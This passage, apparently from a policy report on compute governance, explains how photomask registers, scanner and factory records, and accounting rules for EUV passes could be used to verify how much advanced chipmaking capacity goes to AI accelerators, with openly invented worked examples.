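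A mask can also combine patterns from several files. SEMI (2021) defines a format for job decks, the files that mask tools use to arrange patterns on a plate. A hash of the job deck alone would verify the arrangement but not necessarily the patterns, which may be in other files. The chipmaker would have to hash each pattern file, then hash the deck together with those hashes. It would also need to keep the files unchanged, because saving the same shapes in a different order would change the hash.

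A registered hash doesn't prove anything about the physical mask. A chipmaker could register the hash of one pattern and write another onto the mask, or make two masks from one file and register only the first. Someone has to inspect the mask to confirm that it matches the registered file.

An inspector could check a mask by seeing only part of its pattern. The chipmaker would divide the pattern into 10,000 tiles, hash each one, and then hash the resulting codes together in pairs until one code remained. Only this final code, the root of what is called a Merkle tree, would go into the register. The inspector would choose tiles at random. For each tile, the chipmaker would reveal that part of the pattern and the 14 or so intermediate codes that link it to the registered code. An inspection tool would then compare the tile with the plate. On a full-field mask (104 by 132 millimetres of pattern),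 each tile would be about 1.2 millimetres across.

If a fraction f of the tiles on the plate differed from the file, the chance of finding at least one in n random tiles would be about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the tiles were altered, checking 300 tiles would give about a 95% chance of detecting the change. If the mask carried an entirely different design, checking a handful would probably be enough. The inspector would have to allow for the small errors that every mask has, and the factory could not use the mask during the check. The test would also require an inspection tool whose results the chipmaker could not manipulate, which is hard to arrange when the chipmaker owns the only suitable tools on the site.

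### Masks that don't fit a simple entry

Duplicate masks are the easiest exception to handle. Each copy needs its own entry because it can print wafers independently. The entries would share a design code, layer and hash but have different mask identifiers and different serial numbers for their blanks. If the chipmaker destroys one copy, the others remain active.

When engineers find a bug in a chip, they can often fix it by changing a few wiring layers and leaving the transistors alone. The new masks get new hashes, and the rest of the set stays in use. The foundry may also adjust its corrections to improve yield without changing the circuit. A verifier can tell these cases apart if the register holds hashes of both the layout and the corrected pattern. A new layout hash indicates a change in the design, while a new hash for the corrected pattern alone indicates a change in the process.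 A revision that replaces most of a chip's masks should probably require a new product declaration, since the result could be a different chip under an old code.

Some masks are not used to make a product. Toppan, for example, offers masks for calibrating equipment and for studying how shapes print. The register would list these as test masks, with no customer and perhaps no design code. A chipmaker could use this category to hide production, because a test mask may carry a working copy of a real chip. Limiting the number of passes for each test mask would help, since a mask that prints thousands of wafers is no longer being used mainly for tests.

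When several customers share a prototype mask to save money, the entry should list every design with its position and area instead of giving a single design code. If three designs take up 400, 300 and 158 square millimetres of an 858-square-millimetre field, the entry would give all three areas for use in dividing up the mask's exposures. Each customer could use the Merkle tree to confirm that its own design was in the registered pattern without seeing the other two. Some prototype masks instead carry several layers of one chip, and the scanner exposes only part of the plate at a time. For these, the entry would list the layers and their positions.

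High NA scanners add the opposite problem, one die that needs two masks. The entry for each mask would have to name the other mask and give the number of dies per field as one half. Huang (2026) reports in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* that TSMC plans to use High NA in volume production from 2030, three years before the target for full readiness of larger masks. Paired masks may therefore be common for a while. Larger masks will also need new standards, because T16 and E152 cover only six-inch masks. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2024) proposes a container, called a pod, for 6-by-12-inch masks.

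### The US register of chip layouts

The United States has had a legal register of chip layouts since the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which created a separate form of intellectual property for what it calls mask works. Congress was worried about competitors who photographed the layers of a successful chip and copied them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Federal Statutory Protection for Mask Works* describes a mask work as a series of related images and says its protection differs from copyright in eligibility, duration and remedies. JD Supra's *Understanding Mask Work* says registration allows the owner to sue for infringement.

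An applicant has to deposit pictures of the layout. Under the 2004 text of the Code of Federal Regulations, these must fit an 8½-by-11-inch format and be magnified enough to show every element of the work. For some applications, the owner may add four samples of the chip itself. These rules suited the chips of the 1980s. Enlarging a 20-nanometre line on a modern accelerator to a tenth of a millimetre wide would take a magnification of 5,000, and at that scale a single layer of a full-field die would cover a sheet 130 metres by 165 metres.

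The regulations also let owners protect trade secrets. For a chip already on sale, the owner may withhold up to two layers in every five if it deposits a printout of the design data or a picture with the sensitive parts blocked out. For an unreleased chip, it may withhold any layer on similar terms. Withholding layers leaves the public record permanently incomplete. A hash would be better, because the owner could withhold every layer and still prove later what each one contained.

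The Act has led to very little litigation. Two of the few cases to reach an appeals court were Brooktree v. AMD in 1992 and Altera v. Clear Logic in 2005. Chipmakers now seem to rely much more on patents and secrecy, partly because a rival with only a picture of a modern chip would still lack the process for making it.

The register has more basic limits as a model for mask accounting. Registration is voluntary, and the owner can wait until two years after the chip first goes on sale. Each registration covers the layout as a whole, so a company would make the same filing whether it had one mask set or twenty. The filing doesn't include the serial numbers of mask blanks or the dates when a mask entered use or was destroyed. The way the government wrote the rules may be a better precedent than the rules themselves. The U.S. Copyright Office showed a draft form to the public at a hearing in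 October 1984 and took testimony from the Semiconductor Industry Association. A mask register would need similar help from the companies that understand the files.

An owner who registers a mask work wants the deposit to be accurate, because the owner may need it to win a lawsuit. A chipmaker facing a limit on accelerators, however, could gain from a false entry in a photomask register, so the registrar would need evidence from the blank supplier, the customer and the plate to catch it.

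## What scanners and factory software already record

A chip factory already records nearly everything needed for an exposure log, because it has to supply the scanner with the right mask and recipe for each lot. But the records are in several systems, and joining them takes some work.

The lot in the example below is invented. It carries the hypothetical phone processor from the sample register entry, design D-4471, and is about to have its second wiring level printed. The sequence follows common practice, but details differ between factories.

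### One lot at one EUV step

The manufacturing execution system (MES) lists an EUV exposure as the next operation for a 25-wafer lot. A dispatching program ranks the lot against the others waiting and picks a scanner that engineers have approved for this layer. It also checks that the mask, plate 31842, is available and has passed its last inspection. Overhead vehicles then bring the wafer carrier to the track and the mask pod to the scanner.

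The track reads the carrier's identifier and checks which of its slots contain wafers. If both match the MES records, the factory software sends a job that specifies the recipe and the wafers to process. The track prepares the wafers and passes them to the scanner one at a time.

By now the scanner has loaded the mask and checked its identifier against the recipe. This check matters a lot to the factory because the wrong mask would spoil the layer on all 25 wafers.

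The recipe sets the field layout and the dose, which is the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of resist. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML slides by Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), specifies scanner speeds for a layout of 96 full fields and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. With that layout, a lot of 25 wafers needs 2,400 exposures. ASML (2025) lists its NXE:3800E scanner at 230 wafers an hour, so the lot would take about six and a half minutes, or 16 seconds per wafer. A layer that needs a higher dose takes longer.

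After the last wafer returns to the carrier, the MES records the operation in the lot's history, including the machine, recipe, start and end times, and number of wafers. The mask's identifier may be in the same entry or in a linked record.

The carrier then goes to a measuring tool, which might check three of the 25 wafers. A control program uses the results to calculate small corrections for the next lot with the same layer, scanner and mask, so it needs a record of which scanner and mask printed the wafers. A false mask identifier could cause the program to apply the corrections to the wrong lots and make the alignment worse. A chipmaker that wanted to deceive a verifier would probably have to keep a second, accurate set of records for its own engineers.

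If the measurements show that the new pattern is too far out of alignment, an engineer puts the lot on hold and moves it to a rework route. The lot's history will then contain two exposures of the same layer. The scanner's record of the second exposure may look just like its record of the first, so the explanation for the extra 25 passes has to come from the MES.

Lots don't always stay together. A factory may expose one or two wafers first, measure them, and process the rest only if the results are good. It may also split a lot in two, and the MES then gives the new lot its own number and records which lot it came from. A log with a line for each wafer makes it possible to track these changes without counting any wafer twice.

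### Messages between the scanner and the factory

SEMI publishes standards for most of these messages. The basic one is GEM, the Generic Model for Communications and Control of Manufacturing Equipment, also known as E30. Under GEM, a machine sends a report when a defined event occurs, such as the end of a job. The machine's maker decides many of the available events and data items, and the factory chooses which data to include in the report, so two factories with the same model of scanner may save different data.

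Factories that use 300-millimetre wafers add a group of standards called GEM300. According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E30*, their main functions include getting the right carrier to the machine, specifying jobs, following each wafer inside the machine, and checking that a mask is fit for use. 3D InCites' *GEM and GEM300 Adoption* (2020) explains that most of the main standards have a companion that defines how to send their messages in SECS-II, the industry's common format.

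| Standard | Subject | Information useful for exposure accounting |
|---|---|---|
| E30 (GEM) | General communication | Event code, time and data items chosen by the factory |
| E87 | Wafer carriers | Carrier identifier, occupied slots, lot and wafer identifiers, usage such as product or test |
| E40 and E94 | Jobs | Job identifier, recipe, list of carriers or wafers, order of jobs |
| E90 | Wafers | Wafer and lot identifiers, locations inside the machine with times, processing state |
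| E109 | Masks and pods | Mask and pod identifiers, mask location, lot allocation, usage and qualification |
| E116 | Equipment performance | Whether the machine is busy, idle or blocked, its current task and the time of each change |
| E120, E125, E132 and E134 | Equipment Data Acquisition | Structure of the machine, available data, access rights and data collection plans |

E109 is the most useful of these standards for an exposure log because it connects the mask to the lot. SEMI first published it in 2001, and its abstract covers checking a mask's identifier, moving the mask within the scanner and tracking its usage. PDF Solutions, which sells software for these standards, says that the scanner also reports when it allocates a mask to a lot, and that 300-millimetre factories require E109 on machines that handle masks. A verifier would still need to define "usage", which could mean wafers,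 fields or time on the scanner.

Kontron AIS's *SEMI E109* compares the E109 standard to a combination of E87 and E90 for masks instead of wafers. E90 provides the evidence about individual wafers. According to Kontron AIS's *SEMI E90*, the machine reports a wafer's path and the factory software works out the wafer's processing state. One possible state is "aborted", which could help explain a gap like the invented factory's 600 missing passes.

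SEMI is also still revising E90. It issued the latest technical revision in November 2025, and its China chapter had proposed changes to the December 2024 version, so a log based on E90 should record which version each machine uses. China's involvement is a small advantage for an international scheme, since Chinese engineers already work with the same definitions as everyone else.

The Equipment Data Acquisition standards are a second way to get data out of a machine. eInnoSys (2020), a factory automation company, lists the titles of the four standards in the table. An outside program, called a client, logs in, looks up what data is available and requests a data collection plan. Several clients can collect different data at the same time. The standards are for reading data, while production commands go through GEM. A verifier's program could in principle be another client, but its access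 to a complete exposure record would depend on what data ASML makes available on each model and what the chipmaker permits.

The standards in the table don't guarantee a record of the dose or the number of fields. A scanner maker can offer these through GEM or Equipment Data Acquisition, but it chooses their names and level of detail. A verifier would have to agree with ASML on a fixed list of data items and on whether to count partial fields at the wafer's edge. PDF Solutions' *SEMI E142* describes a standard for wafer maps, which store information by position on the wafer. Such a map could show which fields the scanner printed and, later, which dies passed their tests.

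### The scanner's own logs

Scanners also keep maintenance logs, which contain far more than the messages they send to the factory. In *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis*, Li and van Leeuwen (2022) studied logs from 12 lithography machines from an unnamed manufacturer to detect faults in the robots that move wafers between the track and the scanner. Each log entry had five fields: the machine, an event code, the severity, a description, and the date and time to the second.

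The 12 datasets contained about a million entries, with between 215 and 437 kinds of event in each. Most had nothing to do with the robots. When Li and van Leeuwen ran a standard anomaly-detection program on every kind of event, it detected or predicted the fault on five of the 12 machines. It succeeded on 11 when they gave it only the 40 kinds that their own method selected for each machine. A verifier would have a similar problem with a full maintenance log and would do better to request a short list of events about masks, wafers and exposures.

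None of the five fields is specifically for a mask, lot or wafer. The description might contain these details, since it is a template with values filled in, but a maintenance log is an awkward place to look for them. Scanners generally also produce a report for each lot, with the recipe and the alignment and exposure results for its wafers. Engineers use these reports to find out why a particular wafer went wrong. The reports would probably be the best source for an exposure log, although their contents are largely proprietary.

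Records for individual fields have existed on DUV machines for more than a decade. SmartPulse, a tool from ASML's light-source company Cymer, lets chipmakers monitor a DUV light source field by field (Photonics Online, 2015). An EUV scanner also has to control the dose in every field, so it must have similar data at the moment of exposure, but it may save only an average for the wafer or delete the details after a while.

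Storage would not be a serious obstacle to keeping more data. For the invented factory with 1.2 million passes a year, a log with one 200-byte line per pass would take up 240 megabytes a year. A separate line for each of the 96 fields would raise this to about 23 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Where the data are

*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) illustrates the work involved in joining factory records. The study reconstructed the flow of production from industrial data by combining information on routes and machine qualifications, a snapshot of the lots in progress, an equipment register, and a library of events with their nominal processing times. The resulting event log preserved the order of events but was unsuitable for measuring exact cycle times.

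A verifier should start with the completed operations in each lot's history and use the planned route only to look for missing ones. If a design's route has 20 EUV operations but a finished wafer's history has only 19, either the record is incomplete or the factory changed the process.

Chipmakers rarely publish how long they keep these records. They have good reason to keep lot histories for years, because production can take months and a customer may return a faulty chip years later. They may delete bulky machine data much sooner. The faults in Li and van Leeuwen's study happened between June 2019 and February 2021, and the study came out in August 2022, so at least some extracts from machine logs were kept for 18 months or more.

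In the table, every retention period is inferred. The last column gives the evidence for where each item is and who has it.

| Item | Location | Holder | Likely retention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Factory equipment register, ASML's sales and service records | Chipmaker and ASML | Life of the machine | Documented |
| Mask | Scanner reports, mask management software, lot history | Chipmaker | Years | Scanner reports documented in E109, the rest inferred |
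| Lot | MES lot history, job messages | Chipmaker, often the customer at a foundry | Years | Messages documented in SEMI standards, the rest inferred |
| Wafer | Wafer tracking messages, MES | Chipmaker | Years | Messages documented in E90, storage inferred |
| Time | Scanner log, MES lot history | Chipmaker, and ASML for data it downloads | Months for detailed logs, years for lot history | Scanner log documented, lot history inferred |
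| Fields exposed | Scanner recipe and lot report | Chipmaker | Years for the recipe, perhaps months for the report | Inferred |
| Dose | Scanner recipe and lot report | Chipmaker, perhaps ASML during troubleshooting | Years for the recipe, perhaps months for the report | Inferred for EUV |
| Rework flag | MES lot history | Chipmaker | Years | Inferred |
| Customer or product code | MES product record, order system | Chipmaker and customer | Years | Inferred |

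The scanner's data alone could probably be used to count the passes for each mask. The chipmaker would have to match that data with the MES to separate rework from first exposures, or to assign a pass to a customer's design. The lot number, wafer number and time should be enough to match the records. Clocks on different machines may disagree by a few seconds, which matters little when matching whole lots but could put two neighbouring wafers in the wrong order.

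A recipe is also weaker evidence than a record of the actual exposure. If the recipe specifies 96 fields and the scanner stops after 60, multiplying the number of passes by 96 gives too high a total. The log should use the field count from the completed exposure if the scanner saves it, and otherwise mark the count as an estimate.

### What ASML can see from outside

ASML installs and services the scanners, so it has its own information about them. It also sells a relocation service, so it should know about many of the moves a scanner register would need to record. It provides much of its support remotely. It has used software called secureWISE for this since 2005, according to slides by an ASML engineer. According to *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), the connection can be used to download files on request or on a schedule, monitor performance automatically, view a machine's screen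 and send authorised commands. ASML can take control of the screen only after an operator approves.

Gerhardt says that lithography machines need round-the-clock monitoring and that the amount of machine data has tripled in ten years. The software supports all of ASML's equipment, but some chipmakers may not allow every function. The connection has a firewall and access controls, and chipmakers presumably negotiate which files ASML may take. Those files may include mask and recipe names when an engineer is investigating a fault, but a name like D-4471 would reveal little about the chip without the factory's product list.

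ASML has output figures for individual scanners. Maas and colleagues report that 51 EUV scanners each exposed more than half a million wafers in 2022, compared with 15 in 2021 and one in 2020. Their slides also chart the highest daily output of any scanner in each week from the start of 2018 to early 2023, so ASML must have kept at least some daily figures for about five years. A scanner first exceeded 3,000 wafers in a day in February 2022.

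Customers' EUV scanners had exposed 124 million wafers by the end of March 2023, 13 million more than at the end of 2022. These totals almost certainly count each pass through a scanner, because a wafer returns for each EUV layer. ASML also reports that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest machines, the High NA scanners, by the end of 2025.

These figures could give a verifier a second source for the total number of passes on each scanner. If ASML's figure for a machine was 500,000 and the chipmaker had logged 480,000, the verifier would know to investigate. A count that ASML's own software reads from the scanner would be good evidence, but a count that the chipmaker sends to ASML would add almost nothing, because it would not be independent of the chipmaker's log.

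### Contracts that depend on use

Chipmakers already pay for at least one ASML service by measured use. Under OnPulse, a maintenance contract for light sources, ASML counts the pulses from each source and bills customers monthly. The service comes from Cymer, which made light sources for DUV scanners before ASML bought it in 2013. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* describes continuous remote monitoring and costs that rise with wafer production. ASML's annual report refers to light sources in general, so it doesn't show whether any OnPulse contracts cover EUV.

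One advantage of a pulse bill as evidence is that ASML and the chipmaker each have a reason to catch errors that favour the other, because a higher pulse count would increase what the chipmaker pays ASML.

Pulses are an imperfect measure of output, however. Suppose a DUV scanner prints 100 fields per wafer and uses 400 pulses for each, or 40,000 pulses per wafer. A bill for 800 million pulses would then cover 20,000 wafers. If the process needed twice as many pulses per field, the same bill would cover only 10,000. Calibration also uses pulses, and the bill doesn't identify the mask. OnPulse is a good precedent for metering a light source, but exposure accounting would also need the lot reports.

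Most of ASML's other service contracts have a fixed price. When the price varies, the variable part depends on the system's performance, which could mean its reliability as well as its output. ASML attributes part of the 2025 growth in its service and upgrade sales to certain customers using lithography machines more heavily, so its income depends somewhat on how much the scanners are used.

A scanner's purchase price depends on what the model can do. Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* reports that early standard EUV scanners cost roughly €100 million to €120 million, while more advanced ones start at €170 million. ASML has based its price increases on benefits such as higher output and lower power consumption. Customers pay for a fast scanner's speed even if they leave it idle. No published ASML contract appears to charge for each EUV pass, although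 the company's output figures suggest that doing so would be technically possible.

### How the records differ among chipmakers

A foundry's MES has to keep many customers' lots apart, so it should have a product code for every production lot and a link to the customer's order. Foundries commonly let customers follow their lots online, so a verifier could check the foundry's report by asking a customer how many of its wafers were in production and perhaps which layers they had completed. The customer might know less about rework or wafers that the foundry scrapped and replaced. A foundry also changes masks often and runs many small prototype lots, which makes its exposure log longer and more varied.

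Memory makers produce fewer designs in much larger numbers. A scanner in a memory factory might print the same layer for days, switching to a duplicate mask when one needs cleaning. The log would be simpler, but the customer field would often be empty, because the factory can expose a wafer months before anyone has bought the finished chips. The product code is more useful. HBM dies have vertical connections through the silicon, so the factory should be able to tell HBM lots from conventional DRAM at the scanner.

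A firm that makes its own processors, as Intel mostly does, may be able to trace a chip from wafer exposure to sale within its own systems. But it controls all of those records, and its own designs have no outside customer who could confirm them. The product code at the scanner may refer only to a die. After testing, the company can sell dies from the same wafer under several product names, depending on their speed and how many of their circuits work.

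Assigning each company a single log format would fit Samsung and Intel badly, because both make chips for outside customers as well as their own. Exposure logs could instead have the same basic fields everywhere and require a customer code for foundry lots and a die design code for all other lots.

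## Measuring EUV use and dividing it among products

Two verifiers with the same exposure log could report quite different shares of EUV use for AI accelerators if one counted wafers and the other counted hours on the scanner. The verifier and the chipmaker therefore have to agree on a unit, and also on how to treat passes that don't lead to a finished product, such as rework and tests.

### Five ways to count

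Let u be the amount of EUV use that goes to a product. The share of product i is

shareᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The verifier could measure u in wafers, EUV passes, exposure fields, scanner time or dose-weighted exposure, which is the total light energy that reaches the resist.

A hypothetical country has one logic factory and one memory factory. In one month, it processes 10,000 accelerator wafers with 14 EUV passes each, 10,000 phone processor wafers with 20 each, and 40,000 DRAM wafers with 5 each. That makes 140,000 passes for accelerators, 200,000 for phone processors and 200,000 for DRAM, or 540,000 in all. Wafers take months to finish, so the example assumes production is steady.

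The remaining inputs are also invented. A pass takes 20 seconds for logic and 25 for DRAM. An accelerator wafer has 104 fields and the other wafers have 96, because the accelerator's large die doesn't quite fill the maximum field. The dose is 40 millijoules per square centimetre (mJ/cm²) for logic and 60 for DRAM, and every pass exposes the same area.

In the formulas below, w is the number of wafers, k the passes per wafer, f the fields per pass, t the time per pass, a the exposed area and d the dose.

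| Unit | Formula for u | Accelerators | Phone processors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | w | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| EUV passes | k × w | 25.9% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Exposure fields | k × w × f | 27.5% | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| Scanner time | k × w × t | 23.7% | 33.9% | 42.4% |
| Dose-weighted exposure | k × w × a × d | 21.9% | 31.3% | 46.9% |

Wafers are the simplest unit, but counting them gives a DRAM wafer that goes through EUV scanners five times the same weight as a phone processor wafer that goes through 20 times. A cap on accelerator wafers would also encourage designers to move to processes with more EUV layers, since they could get more computing power from each wafer counted against the cap.

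Counting passes captures this difference, but a quick pass counts the same as a slow one. Under a cap on passes, a chipmaker would gain by printing a layer in fewer passes or by moving it to DUV scanners, which the log doesn't cover.

Counting fields would reveal a pass that printed only part of a wafer, but otherwise the count mostly depends on field size. Accelerators gain 1.6 percentage points in the table only because their fields are smaller, even though each pass covers the same area. Adding up the printed area would avoid this problem.

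When scanners are the bottleneck, scanner time most closely measures the scarce resource, but it depends on the machine as well as the product. If the logic factory sent its accelerator wafers to a faster scanner that needed 16 seconds a pass, their share of scanner time would fall from 23.7% to 19.9% with no change in output.

Dose-weighted exposure gives more weight to layers that need more light. A chipmaker could lower its measured EUV use by switching to a more sensitive resist, without making fewer chips.

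The pass is probably the best basic unit. Passes are counted in whole numbers, each belongs to one mask, and the factory records them anyway. ASML reports energy use in a similar unit, stating that consumption "per wafer pass" has fallen by 57% since 2018. Scanner time would be a useful second measure. The verifier could calculate it from a standard time for each layer, so that a chipmaker could not change the result by moving wafers between machines.

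Whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM) counts as AI hardware can matter as much as the choice of unit. Suppose 10,000 of the 40,000 DRAM wafers are for HBM, and the agreement counts HBM as AI hardware. This adds 50,000 passes to the AI total and raises AI's share of passes from 25.9% to 35.2%. With HBM included, AI's share is 33.3% by wafers and 34.3% by time, so the three units happen to agree much more closely than they do without it.

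Bits, which memory makers often use to measure output, would be a poor basis for dividing EUV use among products. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that HBM takes roughly three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio could approach four with HBM4. At three to one, HBM would account for 25% of DRAM wafers in the invented month but only 10% of the bits.

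### EUV layers per wafer

The result depends heavily on the number of passes per wafer, which chipmakers seldom publish. Most available figures come from the trade press or ASML's investor presentations.

*EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature* (van Gerven) gives up to four EUV layers for TSMC's N7+ process and up to 14 for N5, the 5-nanometre generation. It also reports a forecast by Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, of more than 20 at 3 nanometres. *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (TrendForce, 2024) cites a Korean report of 20 layers at 3 nanometres for Samsung and about 30% more, in the high 20s, at 2 nanometres. *ASML Investor Day takeaways* (van Gerven, 2024) covers ASML's projections for DRAM.

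| Process | EUV layers or exposures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | Up to 4 | Reported |
| TSMC N5 | Up to 14 | Reported |
| TSMC N3 | More than 20 | Forecast before production |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | Reported |
| Samsung 2 nm | High 20s | Reported |
| DRAM in 2025 | 5 | ASML projection |
| DRAM in 2030 | 7 to 10, fewer with High NA | ASML projection |

The figure for N3 is probably too high for most of the wafers TSMC now makes at 3 nanometres. The original version, N3B, was expensive, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected little use of it beyond Apple. TSMC followed it with N3E, which has far fewer EUV layers, according to Chiam and colleagues. Two "3-nanometre" wafers can therefore need quite different numbers of EUV passes, so a verifier should take the number from the factory's route for each design instead of the name of the process. The route also shows which layers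 need more than one EUV pass, which a published layer count may not show.

The invented month resembles 2025, when accelerators used a 5-nanometre process and phone processors used a 3-nanometre one. If the accelerators moved to a process with 20 passes, their share of passes would rise from 25.9% to 33.3%, while their share of wafers would stay at 16.7%.

A change in DRAM can have the opposite effect. If the memory factory moved to a process with 10 EUV passes, accelerators would fall to 18.9% of a larger total, even though the logic factory was making as many as before. A percentage limit would then allow more accelerators, so the verifier should publish the number of passes as well as the share.

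### Seconds per pass

ASML gives a scanner's speed in wafers per hour at a specified dose. Dividing 3,600 by that speed gives the seconds per pass. The speed test in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B* uses 96 full fields, so a wafer with a different layout may take more or less time.

Following the speed through successive models requires several sources. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* gives two speeds for one machine at different doses. Van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* gives the speed of the NXE:3600D. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* reports the NXE:3800E's speed at launch, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* confirms that the company quotes that model's speed at 30 mJ/cm². ASML (2026) announced an upgrade to 230 wafers an hour and the specification of the coming NXE:3800F.

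The two figures for the High NA scanner come from 3DTested's *Intel installs industry's first commercial High-NA EUV lithography tool* and from IT之家's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026), which covers an ASML talk in Taiwan.

| Scanner | Wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 125 | 20 | 28.8 |
| NXE:3400C | 170 | 20 | 21.2 |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 30 | 26.7 |
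| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 | 22.5 |
| NXE:3800E at launch | 195 | 30 | 18.5 |
| NXE:3800E with 2026 upgrade | 230 | 30 | 15.7 |
| NXE:3800F, from 2027 | 260 | Not stated | 13.8 |
| EXE:5200B (High NA), Intel's machine | 175 | 50 | 20.6 |
| EXE:5200B (High NA), September 2026 | 135 | Not stated | 26.7 |

The two rows for the NXE:3400C show why dose is a poor substitute for time. Raising the dose from 20 to 30 adds about 5.5 seconds, or 0.55 seconds for each mJ/cm². If the relationship is a straight line, then

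t ≈ 10 + 0.55 × d

so about 10 seconds of every pass have nothing to do with the dose. The machine probably spends most of them moving the wafer from field to field. A layer with a 50% higher dose takes only about 26% longer, and weighting by dose would exaggerate its use of the scanner. Two minimum specifications are thin evidence for a formula, but the fixed part is clearly large.

Scanner upgrades complicate any accounting based on time. Raising throughput from 195 to 230 wafers an hour cuts the time per pass by 15%, so a product could use less scanner time from one year to the next with the same number of wafers and layers. ASML expects its standard EUV scanners to reach at least 330 wafers an hour around 2030, or about 11 seconds a pass.

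High NA scanners also complicate the count of passes. ASML says customers have shown that one High NA exposure can replace three or four standard ones. Suppose one accelerator layer took four of the accelerators' 14 passes in the invented month, and a High NA scanner printed it in one. Accelerators would then need 11 passes, and their share of all passes would drop to 21.6%, even though the number of chips produced would be the same.

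The saving is smaller for a very large die, which needs two High NA masks for the layer. The chipmaker joins the two halves on the wafer, a technique called stitching. 황 (2026) reports in *인텔·ASML, 하이 NA EUV 양산 확대⋯웨이퍼 100만장 적용* that Intel and ASML support stitching with today's six-inch masks. Two masks require two passes, which would put the accelerator at 12 passes and 23.1% of the total. But each of the two passes prints only half of the wafer's area, which is another reason to log the printed area.

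The same layer of a product can take different amounts of scanner time depending on which scanner exposes it. Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both High NA and standard EUV scanners, according to The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors*. The log should therefore include the scanner model for every pass, and the verifier should report High NA passes separately.

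Actual output also depends on how well a factory runs its machines. AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* reports that, by TSMC's figures, the company's number of EUV scanners rose tenfold from 2019 to 2023, its daily wafers per scanner doubled and its EUV wafer output rose thirtyfold. The first two figures imply only a twentyfold rise in output, so TSMC must have rounded heavily or used different definitions for the three figures. Outsiders can't tell which, because TSMC published the figures only as multiples of the 2019 level. An accounting scheme would need definitions that let an outsider multiply scanners by wafers per scanner and get the reported output.

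### Which passes to charge to a product

All 540,000 passes in the invented month went into ordinary production. A real log would also contain rework, tests and failures, and nobody has published rules for assigning them to products. The rules proposed here are based on the principle that any pass a factory makes because of a product should count toward that product's EUV use.

When a wafer is reworked, both the first exposure and the repeat take up scanner time, so both should count towards the product's EUV use. Estimates of chip output have to leave out the exposures flagged as rework.

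Factories regularly expose test wafers just to check the scanner. These exposures serve every product, so they belong on a separate overhead line, outside the total that the verifier uses to calculate each product's share.

A factory uses **engineering lots** to develop a process or try out a new design. If the mask belongs to a declared design, the passes should count towards that design's product type, since the chips may work and the company may sell them. Passes for general process development go on the overhead line.

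**Scrapped wafers.** If a wafer breaks after seven EUV passes, those passes should still count toward its product's EUV use. The log should show when the factory scrapped the wafer.

**Idle time.** A scanner that is waiting or under repair isn't working on any product, so idle hours should have their own line. The verifier needs to calculate them from actual hours rather than nominal capacity, which can be lower than what a fab can achieve. For example, Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to use more than 100% of its nominal N3 capacity in the second half of 2026.

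When a mask carries several designs, each pass should be divided among them in proportion to their areas. A design with area b is assigned b/A of each pass, where A is the total area of all the designs on the mask.

The table applies each rule separately to the invented month, again using illustrative amounts. On the shared masks, an accelerator prototype takes up 400 of the field's 858 square millimetres.

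| Extra activity | Accelerator share under the rule | Share under another rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rework: 4,200 accelerator passes, 4,000 others | 26.3% | 25.9% if ignored |
| Test wafers: 10,000 passes | 25.9% | 25.5% if added to the total |
| Engineering lots: 20,000 passes for a new accelerator | 28.6% | 25.0% if treated as overhead within the total |
| Scrap: 500 accelerator wafers after 7 passes each | 26.4% | 25.9% if ignored |
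| Idle time: six scanners in a 30-day month | 23.7% of working time | 18.0% of all hours |
| Shared masks: 10,000 passes | 26.3% | 27.3% if the largest design bears every pass |

Most of these choices move the result by less than a percentage point, but they can add up. If all the extra passes occur in the same month, accelerators get 29.6% under the proposed rules. A chipmaker that treated every extra pass as overhead, and left the overhead in the total, would report 23.7%. Engineering lots account for most of the gap. They also leave a chipmaker the most room for interpretation, because the line between a late trial and early production is unclear.

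Idle time affects a time-based figure most. The invented month needs about 3,280 hours of exposure, and six scanners provide 4,320. Real scanners may be unavailable for a substantial part of the month. According to IT之家, ASML's High NA scanners were available 84% of the time in September 2026, and the company aimed for 90% by the end of the year. If the verifier divided accelerators' exposure time by all hours, better maintenance could raise their share even if the product mix stayed the same.

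A further rule would count EUV passes towards the same product when its wafers move between sites. TSMC is shifting some process layers from its N3 factories to others to free up capacity, according to Chiam and colleagues. If a factory sent 2,000 accelerator wafers elsewhere for three EUV passes each, the second factory would log 6,000 passes, which should count towards accelerators. The company-wide total for accelerators would then be the same wherever the work took place. A verifier that looked only at the first site would undercount the product's EUV use by three passes per wafer.

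### Estimates without access to the logs

Outsiders already use sales figures and what they know about the chips to estimate how much advanced chip production goes to AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025. The same four companies used over 90% of HBM by value, and over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that joins accelerators to their memory.

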